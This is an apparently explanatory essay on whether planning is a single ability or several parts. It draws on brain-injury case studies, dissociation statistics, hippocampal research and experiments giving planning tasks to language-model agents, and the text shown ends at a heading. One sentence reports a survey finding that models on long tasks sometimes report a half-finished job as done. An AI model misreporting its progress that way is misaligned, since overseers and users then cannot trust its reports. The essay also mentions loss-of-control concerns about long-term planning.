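# Is planning one ability or several? Evidence from brain injury and AI systems

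## What planning is and the parts it is said to have

Planning is choosing a course of action by considering in advance what different actions would lead to. People plan when they work out a route across town or a career, and computer programs plan when they look several moves ahead in chess. Everyday speech treats planning as one ability that a person has more or less of, and clinical testing often does the same. For example, *Planning and problem solving* (Unterrainer and Owen, 2006) describes the Tower of London as a widely used test of planning ability. In this test, a patient moves coloured beads between three rods to match a target arrangement, ideally in the fewest moves.

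It is an open question whether planning is one ability or a set of parts, such as predicting consequences, thinking of options and keeping hold of a goal. If it is a set, a person or machine might have some of the parts without the rest. In 1935 two neurosurgeons, Wilder Penfield and Joseph Evans, described a young woman who had lost much of her frontal lobes, the front part of the brain behind the forehead, to surgery. As Unterrainer and Owen retell the case, she could still cook each dish of a family meal perfectly well, but she could not plan and prepare the whole meal. She seems to have lost one part and kept another. But related mental abilities also tend to vary together. The review *Elusive Nature of Executive Functions* (2007) reports an experiment by Miyake and colleagues on three of them (switching between tasks, updating what one holds in mind, and holding back a response), which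 that team judged "separable but moderately correlated constructs". Both sides can cite this result, since the correlation could reflect a single shared ability even though the three are separable.

The question has come up again with language models, which are programs that have learned from a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. Software can let a model act on its predictions for hours. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, describes models that solve hard problems in one go but, on a long task, lose track of an earlier decision or report a half-finished job as done. The answer matters beyond psychology because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists carrying out long-term plans among the abilities that would enable a loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it.

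### Four errands

At four o'clock, a woman has to post a parcel, collect a prescription, pick up a coat from the dry cleaner and buy food. The post office closes at 4:30, the pharmacy at 5:10, and the other two shops at 5:30. Each errand takes 20 minutes, including walking.

A person planning her errands needs some way to predict the results of her actions. For instance, she might predict that her second errand will end at 4:40 and that she can't send a parcel if the post office is closed. Whatever she uses to make these predictions is her *world model*. It could be a mental map, a memory of last Saturday or an app on her phone.

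*Option generation* is coming up with possible actions or plans. Four errands can be done in 24 different orders, and she might also think of asking a neighbour to fetch the coat. If she doesn't think of the neighbour, good judgement can't lead her to choose that option.

*Evaluation* is judging how good a candidate or its predicted outcome is. Only four of the 24 orders get everything done in time, because the post office has to come first and the pharmacy cannot come last. She prefers the two that end at the grocer, because the frozen food then spends less time in a bag. If she cannot get everything done, she would rather go without the coat than without the medicine.

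She could do all of this at the kitchen table. Once she is out, she needs *goal maintenance*, which is keeping an adopted goal active through delays, distractions and side tasks, such as a chat with a friend who stops her. It doesn't include standing firm if the friend tries to talk her out of the errands altogether. *Execution* is carrying out the plan's steps and keeping track of the current state, so that she takes the right turning and knows that the parcel has gone but the coat has not. *Monitoring* is noticing that a step has failed or that the plan no longer fits, as when she finds the pharmacy shut for stocktaking.

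*Automated Planning and Acting*, a textbook by Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, gives an example of monitoring with almost no planning. A man leaves a hotel breakfast for his room, takes the stairs because the lift is on another floor, and realises after a few steps that he left his key on the table. He hardly needs a plan to go to his room, but he gets his key back because he notices that it is missing.

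People move back and forth between the parts of planning rather than working through them in order. The errands here are a simplified version of a task from *Cognitive Processes in Planning* (Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth, 1978), in which five people thought aloud while planning a day in an imaginary town with more errands than time. One of them began by evaluating the errands, sorting them into "primary" and "secondary" before he had a route. He decided to head southeast, then changed his mind when he saw that a film near the car park could come last. He had also overlooked a restaurant and a flower shop close to his starting point. When the experimenter pointed them out, he included them at once and reorganised the day around two halves of the town. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth call this opportunistic planning, in which the planner works on whatever part of the plan looks ready for progress. The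 episode with the overlooked shops suggests that the parts might be separable, since someone else supplied the missing options and the rest of his planning carried on, but one remark in one healthy man's transcript cannot show that they are.

### The formal picture

Computer science has a compact way of writing most of this down. A *state*, s, describes the situation as far as it matters: where the woman is, what time it is, which errands she has done. An *action*, a, changes the state. A *transition model*, γ, gives the state that follows:

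s′ = γ(s, a)

Nau (2025) uses this notation in *Acting, Planning, and Learning* and says that planning relies on prediction and search. When outcomes are uncertain, the model gives a probability for each possible next state, P(s′ | s, a). Adding a reward for each action in each state makes the model a Markov decision process, a common framework for sequences of decisions.

The planner also needs a standard of success. This can be a goal, written as a set G of acceptable end states, or a value function V that scores states from worse to better. In the errands example, "all four done before closing" is a goal, which four orders meet, and the preference for buying frozen food last takes a value function to express. A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, … a_N. The planner predicts where it leads by applying γ over and over, starting from the present state s₀:

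s₁ = γ(s₀, a₁), s₂ = γ(s₁, a₂), … s_N = γ(s_N₋₁, a_N)

It then searches for a sequence whose final state lies in G, or has the highest V. With K options at each of N steps, there are K to the power N possible sequences, according to *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026). Four options at four steps make 256 sequences, or 24 if no errand is repeated. Ten errands, about as many as the 1978 subjects had on their lists, can come in more than 3.6 million orders, too many for a person to check one by one. The experiments that Kuperwajs and colleagues review suggest that people drop unpromising branches early and look only a limited number of steps ahead.

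To get anything done, the planner has to act as well, which turns the picture into a loop:

1. Observe the current state s.
2. Search for a good sequence of actions from s, using γ to predict and G or V to judge.
3. Carry out the first action.
4. Update s to the state that results, and go back to the search.

Four of the six parts have an obvious place here. The world model is γ. Option generation is the part of the search that produces sequences, evaluation is the test against G or V, and execution is acting and updating s.

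The mathematical description leaves out goal maintenance because the goal, G, is a fixed symbol that stays the same on every pass through the loop. A brain or a machine has to store its goal and can lose it.

The loop also lacks monitoring, even though it makes a new plan from whatever state it is in. Suppose the woman's state records only her position, the time and the errands done, and her model predicts that pushing the pharmacy door gets her inside. If the door is locked, she pushes, stays where she is, plans again with the same model and decides to push again. She will keep doing this until it is too late to complete the errand. To avoid this, she needs to compare the state that γ predicted with the state she observed, and respond when the two differ. *Other Deliberation Functions* (2016), a later chapter of the Ghallab textbook, treats monitoring as a function beyond planning and acting.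 The chapter pairs it with "goal reasoning", which is assessing whether a goal is still worth pursuing. Goal reasoning is different from remembering the goal, since a planner could be good at assessing goals and still forget what its goal was.

The formal description specifies what a planner has to compute but not what machinery computes it, and the same machinery may compute quantities that have separate symbols. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* describes a network that represents each future moment separately and settles on a whole course of action at once, guided jointly by goals and constraints, rather than trying out sequences one after another. In such a network, producing options and judging them might be a single process. The question is therefore whether the two parts are *causally separable*, meaning that one can be removed, damaged or replaced while the other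 still works.

### Brains and language models

Most of the human evidence comes from damage to a few places in the brain. The frontal lobes hold more than 30 percent of the cells of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, according to Unterrainer and Owen. Their forward part, the prefrontal cortex, has long been considered the seat of planning. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is its lower, inner part, above the eye sockets, and appears mostly in research on how people value things. The hippocampus is a curved structure deep in each side of the brain that supports memory and a sense of place. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, Kuperwajs and colleagues report, activity in its hippocampus sweeps ahead along the paths it could take, which looks much like a world model at work. Planning does not depend on any one of these regions alone. Unterrainer and Owen note that people with mild Parkinson's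 disease, which affects structures deeper in the brain, have planning difficulties similar to those of people with frontal lobe damage.

A language model by itself only produces text. It works from its *context*, the text available to it at that moment, which can include instructions, its own earlier output and the results of its actions. A *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions so that it can act. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) adds that the scaffold structures the model's reasoning and planning, so some of an AI system's planning may happen outside the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an *agent* as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals and carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. Chen and colleagues use the word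 more narrowly, for the model and the way it turns output into actions, but not the scaffold.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn rewards. A reasoning or "thinking" model is a language model that developers have trained, largely in this way, to write out a long stretch of working before it answers. An agent trained by reinforcement learning can also behave well without planning. In "model-free" reinforcement learning, the agent learns to repeat whatever has earned rewards, without predicting consequences. Someone who runs the same four errands every Saturday may be doing much the same, so her punctuality is little evidence of how well she plans unless something disrupts the routine, such as the pharmacy moving.

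### Devising a plan and seeing it through

In the narrow sense, planning ends once the plan is made. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth define planning this way, as "the predetermination of a course of action aimed at achieving a goal", and call the second stage, monitoring and guiding the execution, "control". Kuperwajs and colleagues' definition is narrower still because it requires the planner to pick the option with the highest expected value. Taken literally, it excludes the woman who settles for the first order of errands that works. In the broad sense, planning also includes goal maintenance, execution and monitoring.

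Some disagreements about who or what can plan come down to whether planning includes carrying out the plan. If an agent writes a sound ten-step plan but drifts from it at step six, one researcher may say that it can plan but cannot follow through, and another that it cannot plan, even if they agree on every fact about the agent. Older evidence can be similarly ambiguous. Penfield and Evans's patient was unable to "plan and prepare" a family meal, but it is unclear from this description whether she could not work out the order of the dishes or worked it out and lost track of it while cooking. Only the first would be a failure of planning in the narrow sense.

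Planning in the narrow sense is defined by the kind of work involved, not by when it happens, and it can resume at any point during a task. Ghallab and colleagues hold that an actor finishes deliberating before it acts only in exceptional circumstances. In their example, a robot sent to fetch an object from another room plans to "open door" and has to find out on arrival what kind of door it is. They also think that planning in the narrow sense is "seldom sufficient" for acting well.

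### Other ways to divide it

The six parts are one division among several. The neuropsychologist Muriel Lezak divided executive function, the abilities with which people direct their own behaviour towards goals, into volition, planning, purposive action and effective performance, as *Elusive Nature of Executive Functions* records. Volition is forming an intention in the first place, and effective performance includes checking and correcting one's own work. Chen and colleagues sort research on language-model agents under six headings, of which planning, memory and execution concern what an agent does on a task. The three schemes line up roughly like this:

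| Part | In the formal picture | Lezak | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | γ | Planning | Planning |
| Option generation | Producing sequences | Planning | Planning |
| Evaluation | G or V | Planning | Planning, with no heading of its own |
| Goal maintenance | Absent | Purposive action | Memory, in part |
| Execution | Acting, updating s | Purposive action | Execution |
| Monitoring | Absent | Effective performance | Execution, under "recovery" |

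Lezak's list includes forming a goal, whereas the six parts begin with a goal already adopted and so have no place for someone who never thinks of going out. But her list has only one entry for "planning", which groups a patient who cannot foresee consequences with one who foresees them and judges them badly. The survey also uses "evaluation" as a heading, but for how researchers test agents, not how an agent weighs its options.

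Another approach treats planning as a combination of more general abilities. In *Executive Dysfunction*, a guide for clinicians, Rabinovici, Stephens and Possin (2015) divide executive function into working memory, inhibition, set shifting (switching from one rule or task to another) and fluency. They say that these act together to guide higher-order abilities such as planning. On this view, the abilities used in planning also serve activities that don't involve it. A weak working memory could then impair both option generation and goal maintenance, which would make the two look like one ability on a test.

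None of these lists is itself evidence of how planning divides into parts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a single annotator sorted the papers, largely by rule, and that 13.8 percent of the titles contain keywords from two or more of the six headings. Their headings reflect how engineers divide their work, which is at best a hint about how the ability divides.

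## What would show that two abilities are separate

Calling two parts of planning separate can mean three things. It can mean only that we can distinguish them in thought, as in the formal picture, where γ stands for prediction and V for judgement. It can mean that they are causally separable, so that one can fail while the other still works. Or it can mean that they vary independently across people or systems, so that we can't infer how well a person judges from how well she predicts.

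A car's two front tyres are causally separable but do not vary independently. A nail can flatten the left tyre and leave the right one intact. But across many cars, the tread on the left closely tracks the tread on the right, because both tyres have covered the same miles. Similarly, a strong correlation between two abilities does not by itself show that they are one ability.

Naming objects and naming actions may be separate skills even though patients' scores on them are closely related. Researchers working in English, Italian and Chinese have reported some patients who are worse at naming actions and others who are worse at naming objects. In *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003) compared both skills in 157 patients from one hospital in Rome, most of whom had damage to the left half of the brain. The two scores had a correlation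 of 0.84, where 1 would mean that either score perfectly predicts the other. If the skills were unrelated, nine or ten patients should have scored at least one standard deviation above average on one and at least one below average on the other, but none did. Bates and colleagues point out that the severity of an injury tends to push all of a patient's scores in the same direction, and that education and intelligence from before the injury can have a similar effect. These influences could make scores on separate skills rise and fall together, so a high correlation is weak evidence that two skills are one.

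A low correlation between two tests can also be misleading, because an unreliable test correlates weakly with every other test. Chance differences between its scores and another test's scores can look like real differences between abilities.

### Single and double dissociations

Most arguments that two abilities are causally separate in people start from a dissociation, such as when a stroke patient fails a test of thinking up plans but passes a test of judging them. The patient may have lost the ability to generate options but kept the ability to evaluate them. But the first test may also be harder, in which case someone who had lost a little general mental capacity could fail it and still pass the second.

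In a double dissociation, a second patient shows the opposite pattern. If thinking up plans were just the harder test, nobody should pass it and fail the easier one. Bates and colleagues trace this reasoning to 1825, when the French physician Bouillaud argued that two activities are functionally separate if damage can disrupt each without the other.

Comparing each patient's two scores can still produce a false double dissociation. Bates and colleagues imagine tests that all draw on one resource, such as attention. On test A, scores fall steadily as the resource declines. On test B, scores hardly change until about 30 percent of the resource is gone, then drop sharply. A patient who has lost 25 percent will do better on B than on A, and a patient who has lost 70 percent will do better on A than on B. The two patients show opposite patterns even though they differ only in how much of the resource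 they have lost.

In this example, though, the first patient outscores the second on both tests because she has more of the resource. So it helps to check whether each patient beats the other on one test. Losing a single resource can't produce that result if having more of it never hurts. Some traits can hurt, however. Caution, for example, helps when mistakes are serious but hurts when time is short. Kadlec and van Rooij favour a more demanding pattern, the "reversed association", in which two scores rise or fall together in some comparisons and move in opposite directions in others. Following Dunn and Kirsner, they hold that this pattern is enough to infer at least two processes.

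Identifying the processes is harder. One man can eat prawns but not peanuts, and another can eat peanuts but not prawns, but people don't have separate organs for digesting the two foods. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* makes this point with a simple electrical system whose parts the researchers damaged systematically, and argues that double dissociations typically do not reveal a system's modules even when it has them. The usual inference from patients assumes that the mind has discrete components and that brain damage sometimes affects only one of them, as *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* explains.

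### How big the gap has to be

Under the conventional rule, a patient has a dissociation if she is impaired on one task and within normal limits on another. If "impaired" means scoring below the 5th percentile for healthy people, a patient at the 4th percentile on one task and the 6th on the other counts as having a dissociation, even though her two scores are almost the same.

Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray (2003), in *Wanted*, added a requirement that the patient's scores on the two tasks differ significantly from each other. The comparison starts by putting both scores on a common scale, using the mean and standard deviation (SD) of a healthy control group:

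z_X = (patient's score on X − control mean on X) / control SD on X

After doing the same for task Y, the researcher takes the difference, D = z_X − z_Y, and asks how often a healthy person would show a gap that large. The answer depends on r, the correlation between the two tasks among controls, because the standard deviation of D is √(2 − 2r). If r is 0, the standard deviation is 1.41, so a gap of 1.5 is unremarkable. If r is 0.84, it is 0.57, so the same gap is more than two and a half standard deviations, which few healthy people would show. In practice the test also allows for the uncertainty from a small control group.

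Under the version Crawford and Garthwaite later settled on, a patient shows a "classical" dissociation if she scores significantly below controls on one task and her D also differs significantly from theirs. They compared this rule with the conventional one in *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single-case studies* (2005) by simulating large numbers of cases. The conventional rule very often misclassified simulated patients with equal deficits on both tasks as having a dissociation. The stricter rule kept such errors to an acceptable level.

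### Two women and two planning tests

In *Travel Planning Ability in Right Brain-Damaged Patients*, Bocchi, Palmiero and colleagues (2020) applied the stricter rule to planning. They tested two women, a 65-year-old teacher (Patient 1) and a 51-year-old healthcare worker (Patient 2), about two months after each had a stroke in the right half of the brain. Both reasoned normally and had no difficulty with standard memory tests.

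One of the tests was a 16-problem version of the Tower of London, a planning test in which participants move beads. They earned three points for solving a problem on the first attempt, two points on the second and one point on the third, so the maximum score was 48.

The other was the Minefield Task, which uses a chessboard carpet 2.5 metres across. The participant has ten seconds to study the board with felt "mines" on some of its squares. The experimenters then blindfold her, remove the mines and mark a start and a finish. After the blindfold comes off, she has to trace the shortest route that avoids the squares where the mines were. The number of mines rises from two to nine, and the score is the largest number she manages.

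| | Tower of London (max. 48) | Minefield Task (max. 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of ten healthy controls | 36.5 | 5.1 |
| Approximate cut-off for a deficit | 24 | 2.2 |
| Patient 1 | 24 | 9 |
| Patient 2 | 46 | 2 |

Bocchi and colleagues do not report cut-offs, so the ones in the table are calculated from their test statistics. About 5 percent of healthy people would score below them. Both deficits are close to the cut-off. Patient 1 scored at it, and Patient 2 would have been in the normal range if she had coped with one more mine.

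The gaps between each woman's scores are more striking. Only about 0.2 percent of healthy people would show a gap as large as Patient 1's in the same direction, and about 0.9 percent would show one as large as Patient 2's. But much of each gap comes from the test the woman did well on. Patient 1 got the highest possible Minefield score, and Patient 2 came within two points of the maximum on the Tower. Some people are better with routes than with puzzles all their lives, so part of each gap may have existed before the stroke. Bocchi and colleagues also acknowledge that ten controls is a small group.

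Even so, each woman did much better than the other on one of the two tests. If planning were a single ability and a stroke had simply left one of them with less of it, she should have done worse on both.

The women may not have lost the ability to plan. Bocchi and colleagues acknowledge that Patient 2 may have had trouble remembering positions in a space she can walk through, or picturing such a space. She did well on a test of remembering a route through the same kind of space, which counts against the memory explanation. But that test did not require her to work out a route around remembered obstacles, and nobody measured how well she remembered where the mines were.

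Patient 2 may have a poor world model of places but a good one of beads on pegs. If so, planning may divide by subject matter as well as into the six parts, and a patient who fails a test of option generation with one kind of material might pass with another. A researcher would need to test a part with more than one kind of material before concluding that a patient has lost it altogether.

### Clinical tests given to chatbots

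Researchers can extend this work to AI by giving language models the tests that clinicians give to patients. Loconte, Orrù and colleagues (2024) did this in *Challenging large language models' "intelligence" with human tools*. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Italian tests of abilities that depend on the frontal lobes. For the Tower of London, they described the beads and pegs in words and showed each model one worked example. Each model had three attempts at each of 12 problems, and the researchers pointed out any broken rule before it tried again.

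GPT-3.5 scored 7 out of 36 points, GPT-4 scored 8, Claude 2 scored 2 and Llama 2 scored 0. The researchers classed all four as severely impaired. Companies released these models in 2022 and 2023 and have since replaced them, but the reasons the scores are hard to interpret still apply.

GPT-4 was within the normal human range on everything except planning. In a patient, that would look like a selective loss of planning, but the models took the test under different conditions. A patient moves real beads on real pegs, so she can see the current position whenever she looks, and a short peg has no room for extra beads. The models worked in text, so they had to keep track of the beads and the peg limits themselves.

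The models' mistakes suggest that this mattered. They failed mainly by making illegal moves, and GPT-3.5 often misdescribed the position it had reached. Loconte and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a monitoring system. Poor execution would explain the illegal moves equally well, because a model that has lost track of the beads will try to move one that is trapped under another. GPT-4 did answer all five of the researchers' questions about where beads were in an arrangement, but those beads did not move. Under either explanation, the models need not have been bad at searching for a plan.

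Clinical tests can isolate a part of planning in people because clinicians can usually assume the other requirements are met, or check them separately. Nearly every adult patient can see the beads and follow the instructions in her own language. A language model, however, may have trouble even with the language of the test. Italian made up only 0.11 percent of Llama 2's training text, and the model's answers included invented words such as "apologizzare".

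A model can also pass a test without the ability that the test measures in people. Loconte and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned the figurative meanings of the test's idioms from their training text, without needing to work them out. They doubt that this explains every good result, because some of the tests had never been online.

It is also unclear which people to compare a model with. Clinicians can compare a patient with people of similar age and education, but a language model has no age or schooling. On a test of spotting absurd statements, GPT-3.5 was impaired by the standards of people aged 31 to 45 with more than 15 years of education, but in the normal range for people aged 61 to 75 with three to seven years.

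### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can intervene on an AI system in ways that they cannot on a patient, and compare its performance with and without the intervention. For example, they can do one part of the planning for it. In the text version of the Tower, a small program could report where the beads are after every move. If a model then solved problems that it had failed before, this would show that its search had been good enough to solve them but its tracking had not. The program should report only the beads' positions, because listing the legal moves would also help the model generate options.

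Researchers can also remove part of a system. Loconte and colleagues describe a planning system by Webb and colleagues that combined six modules with separate jobs, such as proposing actions or predicting results. When Webb and colleagues removed the Monitor, which checked proposed moves against the rules, the system did much worse on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and tended to propose more illegal moves. This shows that rule-checking is causally separable in a system designed with a separate module for it. A single model that does the whole task may not divide the work in the same way.

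A third method keeps the system intact and varies one demand of the task. Researchers could give a model a complete list of moves and ask only for the final position of the beads, first with five moves and then with fifty. The model already has the plan, so if it does worse on the longer list, poor search is not the reason. The longer list is also a longer text, so a careful experimenter would pad the short list with irrelevant words to make the two equal in length.

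These methods can also produce double dissociations. If a program that tracks the beads fixed one model's failures but not another's, and a list of promising plans did the reverse, it would be hard to explain both results by saying that one model was simply the better planner.

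## Predicting the consequences of actions

A planner predicts with its world model, which is γ in the formal picture. Engineers use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term covers learned simulators, video generators and models that predict observations and actions together. A stricter definition comes from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. For them, a world model is any approximation of the environment's true transition probabilities with a limited error:

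|P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε

P is the real probability, P̂ is the model's estimate, and ε is the largest permitted error. If the probability that the pharmacy has a medicine in stock is 0.8 and the woman with the four errands estimates it at 0.75, her error is 0.05.

Predicting the next state differs from knowing facts. The woman may know that the pharmacy closes at 5:10 and still fail to work out that a long queue at the post office will make her arrive too late. Prediction also differs from keeping track of the present state, which is part of execution. She may know what happens when she hands over a parcel but forget whether she has already done so. If a planner is wrong about the present state, its predictions will usually be wrong even if its γ is perfect, because γ takes the present state as input.

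### Imagining a scene

People with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain often keep their knowledge of facts but lose the ability to picture events. McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018) write in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* that these patients remember their home address and the name of their school but cannot clearly picture a moment from their past. They also seem to have trouble visualising routine events such as a trip to the grocer.

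People with amnesia can have difficulty thinking about the future as well as remembering the past. Henry Molaison became amnesic in 1953, when surgeons treating his epilepsy removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes, including the hippocampi. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* reports that when someone asked him in 1992 what he would do the next day, he answered "whatever is beneficial".

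Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007), in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, tested this more formally. They asked five amnesic men and ten healthy men of similar age, education and verbal IQ to imagine ten situations, such as lying on a white sandy beach in a tropical bay, and to describe them in as much detail as possible. The patients' descriptions averaged 27.5 on a 60-point scale of richness, against 45.1 for the healthy men's. The patients tended to report separate images instead of a whole scene. On an index of how well each scene held together in space, they averaged 0.1, against 3.7 for the healthy men.

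A lack of facts does not explain the result. The patients still had the general knowledge they acquired before their illness, and their executive functions were normal. The researchers also gave one patient photographs, sounds and smells that matched each scene, but he did no better.

One of the five patients, P01, imagined scenes as well as the healthy men did. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, found a second such case, Jon, who has been amnesic since early in life. Both men had lost half the volume of their hippocampi, but brain scans showed activity in the remaining tissue, which may have been enough for the task. The scoring is another weakness of the 2007 experiment. The main scorer knew which men were patients, and a second scorer, who did not, checked the descriptions of only two participants.

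The larger problem is that nobody in the experiment had to predict the result of an action. Mullally and Maguire (2014) came closer to testing this in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*. They asked patients with damage to both hippocampi how events might have turned out differently, using two tasks that did not rely on personal memories. Apart from a subtle difference, the patients could change the order of events and find plausible alternatives about as well as healthy people. So people who lose the ability to picture a scene may still have other ways to work out consequences.

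### The two-step task

*A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* (Geerts, Chersi and colleagues, 2020) describes a task, designed by Daw and colleagues, that tests whether people use predictions when they choose. The participant first chooses between two symbols. The left one leads to a pink screen 70 percent of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, and the right one does the reverse. On the screen that appears, the participant chooses again and may win a reward. The chances of a reward drift between 25 and 75 percent, so there is always something new to learn.

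Suppose a participant chooses left, lands on the blue screen by an unlikely transition, and wins. Someone who simply repeats whatever earned a reward will choose left again. Someone who uses a model of the task will switch to the right symbol, because it is the more likely way back to blue. Researchers can measure this difference from how often a participant repeats the first choice:

model-based score = (repeats after common win − repeats after rare win) − (repeats after common loss − repeats after rare loss)

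"Common" and "rare" refer to the transition on the previous round. Participants who ignore the transitions score about zero, and those who use them to plan score above zero. Healthy people use a mixture of the two strategies.

Vikbladh, Meager and colleagues (2019), in *Hippocampal Contributions to Model-Based Planning and Spatial Memory*, gave the task to patients who had lost part of the hippocampus when surgeons removed the front of a temporal lobe. The patients planned less than healthy people and were worse at remembering places in relation to the boundaries of a space. The surgery removed other tissue too, but the planning deficit was larger in patients with more damage to the right hippocampus, even after the researchers accounted for the total size of the damage.

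In healthy participants, those who planned more on the two-step task also relied more on boundaries to remember places. Differences in IQ did not explain this link, which was weaker in Vikbladh and colleagues' patients. Vikbladh and colleagues infer that both abilities depend on the hippocampus. The Minefield and the two-step task both require a person to use a remembered layout or set of transitions, whereas the Tower of London leaves its beads in view. This difference could explain why Bocchi and colleagues' Patient 2 did well on the Tower of London and badly on the Minefield, a result that otherwise seems to suggest separate world models for different subjects.

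The deficit on the two-step task might not be a loss of step-by-step prediction. Geerts and colleagues show that a simpler mechanism, the *successor representation*, can produce the same choices. For each state s, it stores M(s, s′), the number of future visits to each other state s′ that the agent can expect, with later visits counting for less. The value of a state is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

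where R(s′) is the reward in state s′ and the sum runs over all states. An agent with this table can adjust as soon as a reward moves, without simulating any steps. But if a road closes, the table still reflects the old routes until the agent relearns it. The transition probabilities in the two-step task never change, so the task can't distinguish the two mechanisms. Changing them halfway through and telling participants about the change would help to do so.

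The task also does not always elicit planning, even in healthy people. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* used a version of it and found no evidence of model-based planning in 30 patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage, 19 patients with damage elsewhere or 20 healthy people. A low score is therefore little evidence of impaired planning unless a comparison group scores higher, as one did in the study by Vikbladh and colleagues.

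Experiments on rodents partly support the idea that the hippocampus is needed for planning. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* reports that temporarily inactivating its upper part selectively impaired model-based planning in a rodent version of the task. But Geerts and colleagues point to other experiments in which rodents with hippocampal damage still adjusted how they pressed a lever after the food it delivered had lost its value. Following Miller and colleagues, they suggest that the hippocampus matters when an animal has to link several actions and outcomes, whereas pressing a lever for food involves only one link. If so, someone could lose the ability to chain predictions together but still be able to make each prediction separately.

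### Ten euros tomorrow or twenty in nine months

Most people value a reward less if they have to wait for it, which psychologists call delay discounting. A common formula is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the amount, D is the delay and k measures impatience. If k is 0.05 per month, €20 in nine months is worth about €13.80 now, so the person would turn down €10 tomorrow to get it.

Kwan, Craver, Rosenbaum and colleagues studied people with hippocampal amnesia who could not imagine future events in detail, and found that their future-oriented choices were relatively intact. This finding is reported in *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* (Seinstra, Grzymek and Kalenscher, 2015), which also describes a later experiment in which participants imagined spending money they would receive later. This made healthy people more patient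 but had no such effect on people with amnesia. Imagining the future can therefore affect how much people value a reward, but they do not need to imagine it to value a delayed reward normally.

These results suggest that people can still evaluate outcomes after losing the ability to imagine them in detail. They don't show that the patients could plan, because the experimenter told them what each choice would bring. A patient who can weigh €10 against €20 might still be unable to work out which of two jobs would earn her more.

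Other evidence links poor memory or hippocampal damage to impatience. *Subjective Time in Dementia* reports that people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment discount delayed rewards more steeply when their memory and future thinking are worse. But Alzheimer's disease damages much of the brain, so the overall severity of the disease could explain both problems. *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* reports that rats with hippocampal damage also discount more steeply. Rats have to learn the reward and delay for each choice from experience, whereas patients are told them, which may explain some of the difference between the species.

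Ordinary differences in memory seem to matter little for patience. Seinstra and colleagues tested 58 healthy adults aged 60 to 89 and found no clear overall relationship between memory for personal events and patience. Men who remembered personal events better were more patient, while women who did tended to be less patient. The researchers had not predicted this pattern.

### Language models that simulate an environment

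Engineers can build a world model as a separate program. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes language models trained to simulate the environments in which other language models act. Given the current state and an agent's action, the simulator predicts how the environment will respond. The paper explores both keeping the simulator separate from the agent and combining the two in one model.

In the first arrangement, prediction is causally separable from choosing, because an engineer can replace the simulator without changing the agent. But the two may still depend on the same abilities. *Qwen-AgentWorld* lists reasoning, knowledge, following instructions and handling long contexts as requirements for accurate prediction, and an agent needs all of these too. Training a model to predict better might therefore also make it a better agent.

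### Losing track of the world

A language model can also know how an environment works but lose track of its current state. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) tested whether this happens before agents start to make mistakes. They built three simulated environments in which an agent had to move objects between containers, find its way through locked doors, or use software tools in the right order. The simulator recorded the true state after every action.

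At each step, the agent called its language model three times. A Planner read a written record of the current state and chose an action. An Updater then revised the record using what the agent observed. The third call checked the action for errors but could not change anything. Song and Cai could compare the agent's record with the true state at every step.

Song and Cai varied the number of things the agent had to track (the state size) and the number of conditions it had to meet before acting. The main experiment covered 16 combinations, with 100 runs each. On the object-moving puzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time with a state size of 5 and never with a state size of 20 or more. A finer scan put its breaking point at a state size of about 14. They compare this to water boiling, because a small increase in difficulty near that point causes a large drop in success.

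The record usually became inaccurate before the model took an invalid action. Song and Cai looked at failed runs near the breaking point and found the step at which the record's accuracy, averaged over the last few steps, fell below half. Across the three environments and two models, this drop came before the first invalid action in 71 to 78 percent of runs and at the same step in most of the others. The invalid action came first in at most 3 percent of runs. The median gap was two steps. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on the object-moving puzzle, the record was 84 percent accurate three steps before the first invalid action and 39 percent accurate at the step of that action.

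Losing track of the state is a failure of execution, although Song and Cai call this a collapse of the agent's world model. The agent may have been able to predict what every action would do, but worked from an outdated record of the situation.

The record went wrong before the invalid actions appeared, but this does not prove that it caused them. An overloaded model might get worse at both jobs, with errors appearing in the record first. Counting invalid actions also misses moves that are permitted but pointless, so poor planning could have begun earlier without being noticed. A more direct test would give the Planner the simulator's true state at every step, much as a program could report the beads' positions in the Tower of London.

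The sharpness of the collapse is also uncertain. Song and Cai chose the object-moving puzzle for their main experiment partly because a pilot had shown large drops in success on it. They conclude that stronger models break down later, but GPT-4o broke down at a state size of about 16 and the smaller GPT-4o mini at about 19. All the models they tested are small or old by 2026 standards, so the breaking points are weak evidence about the best current systems.

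### Why a general agent must contain a world model

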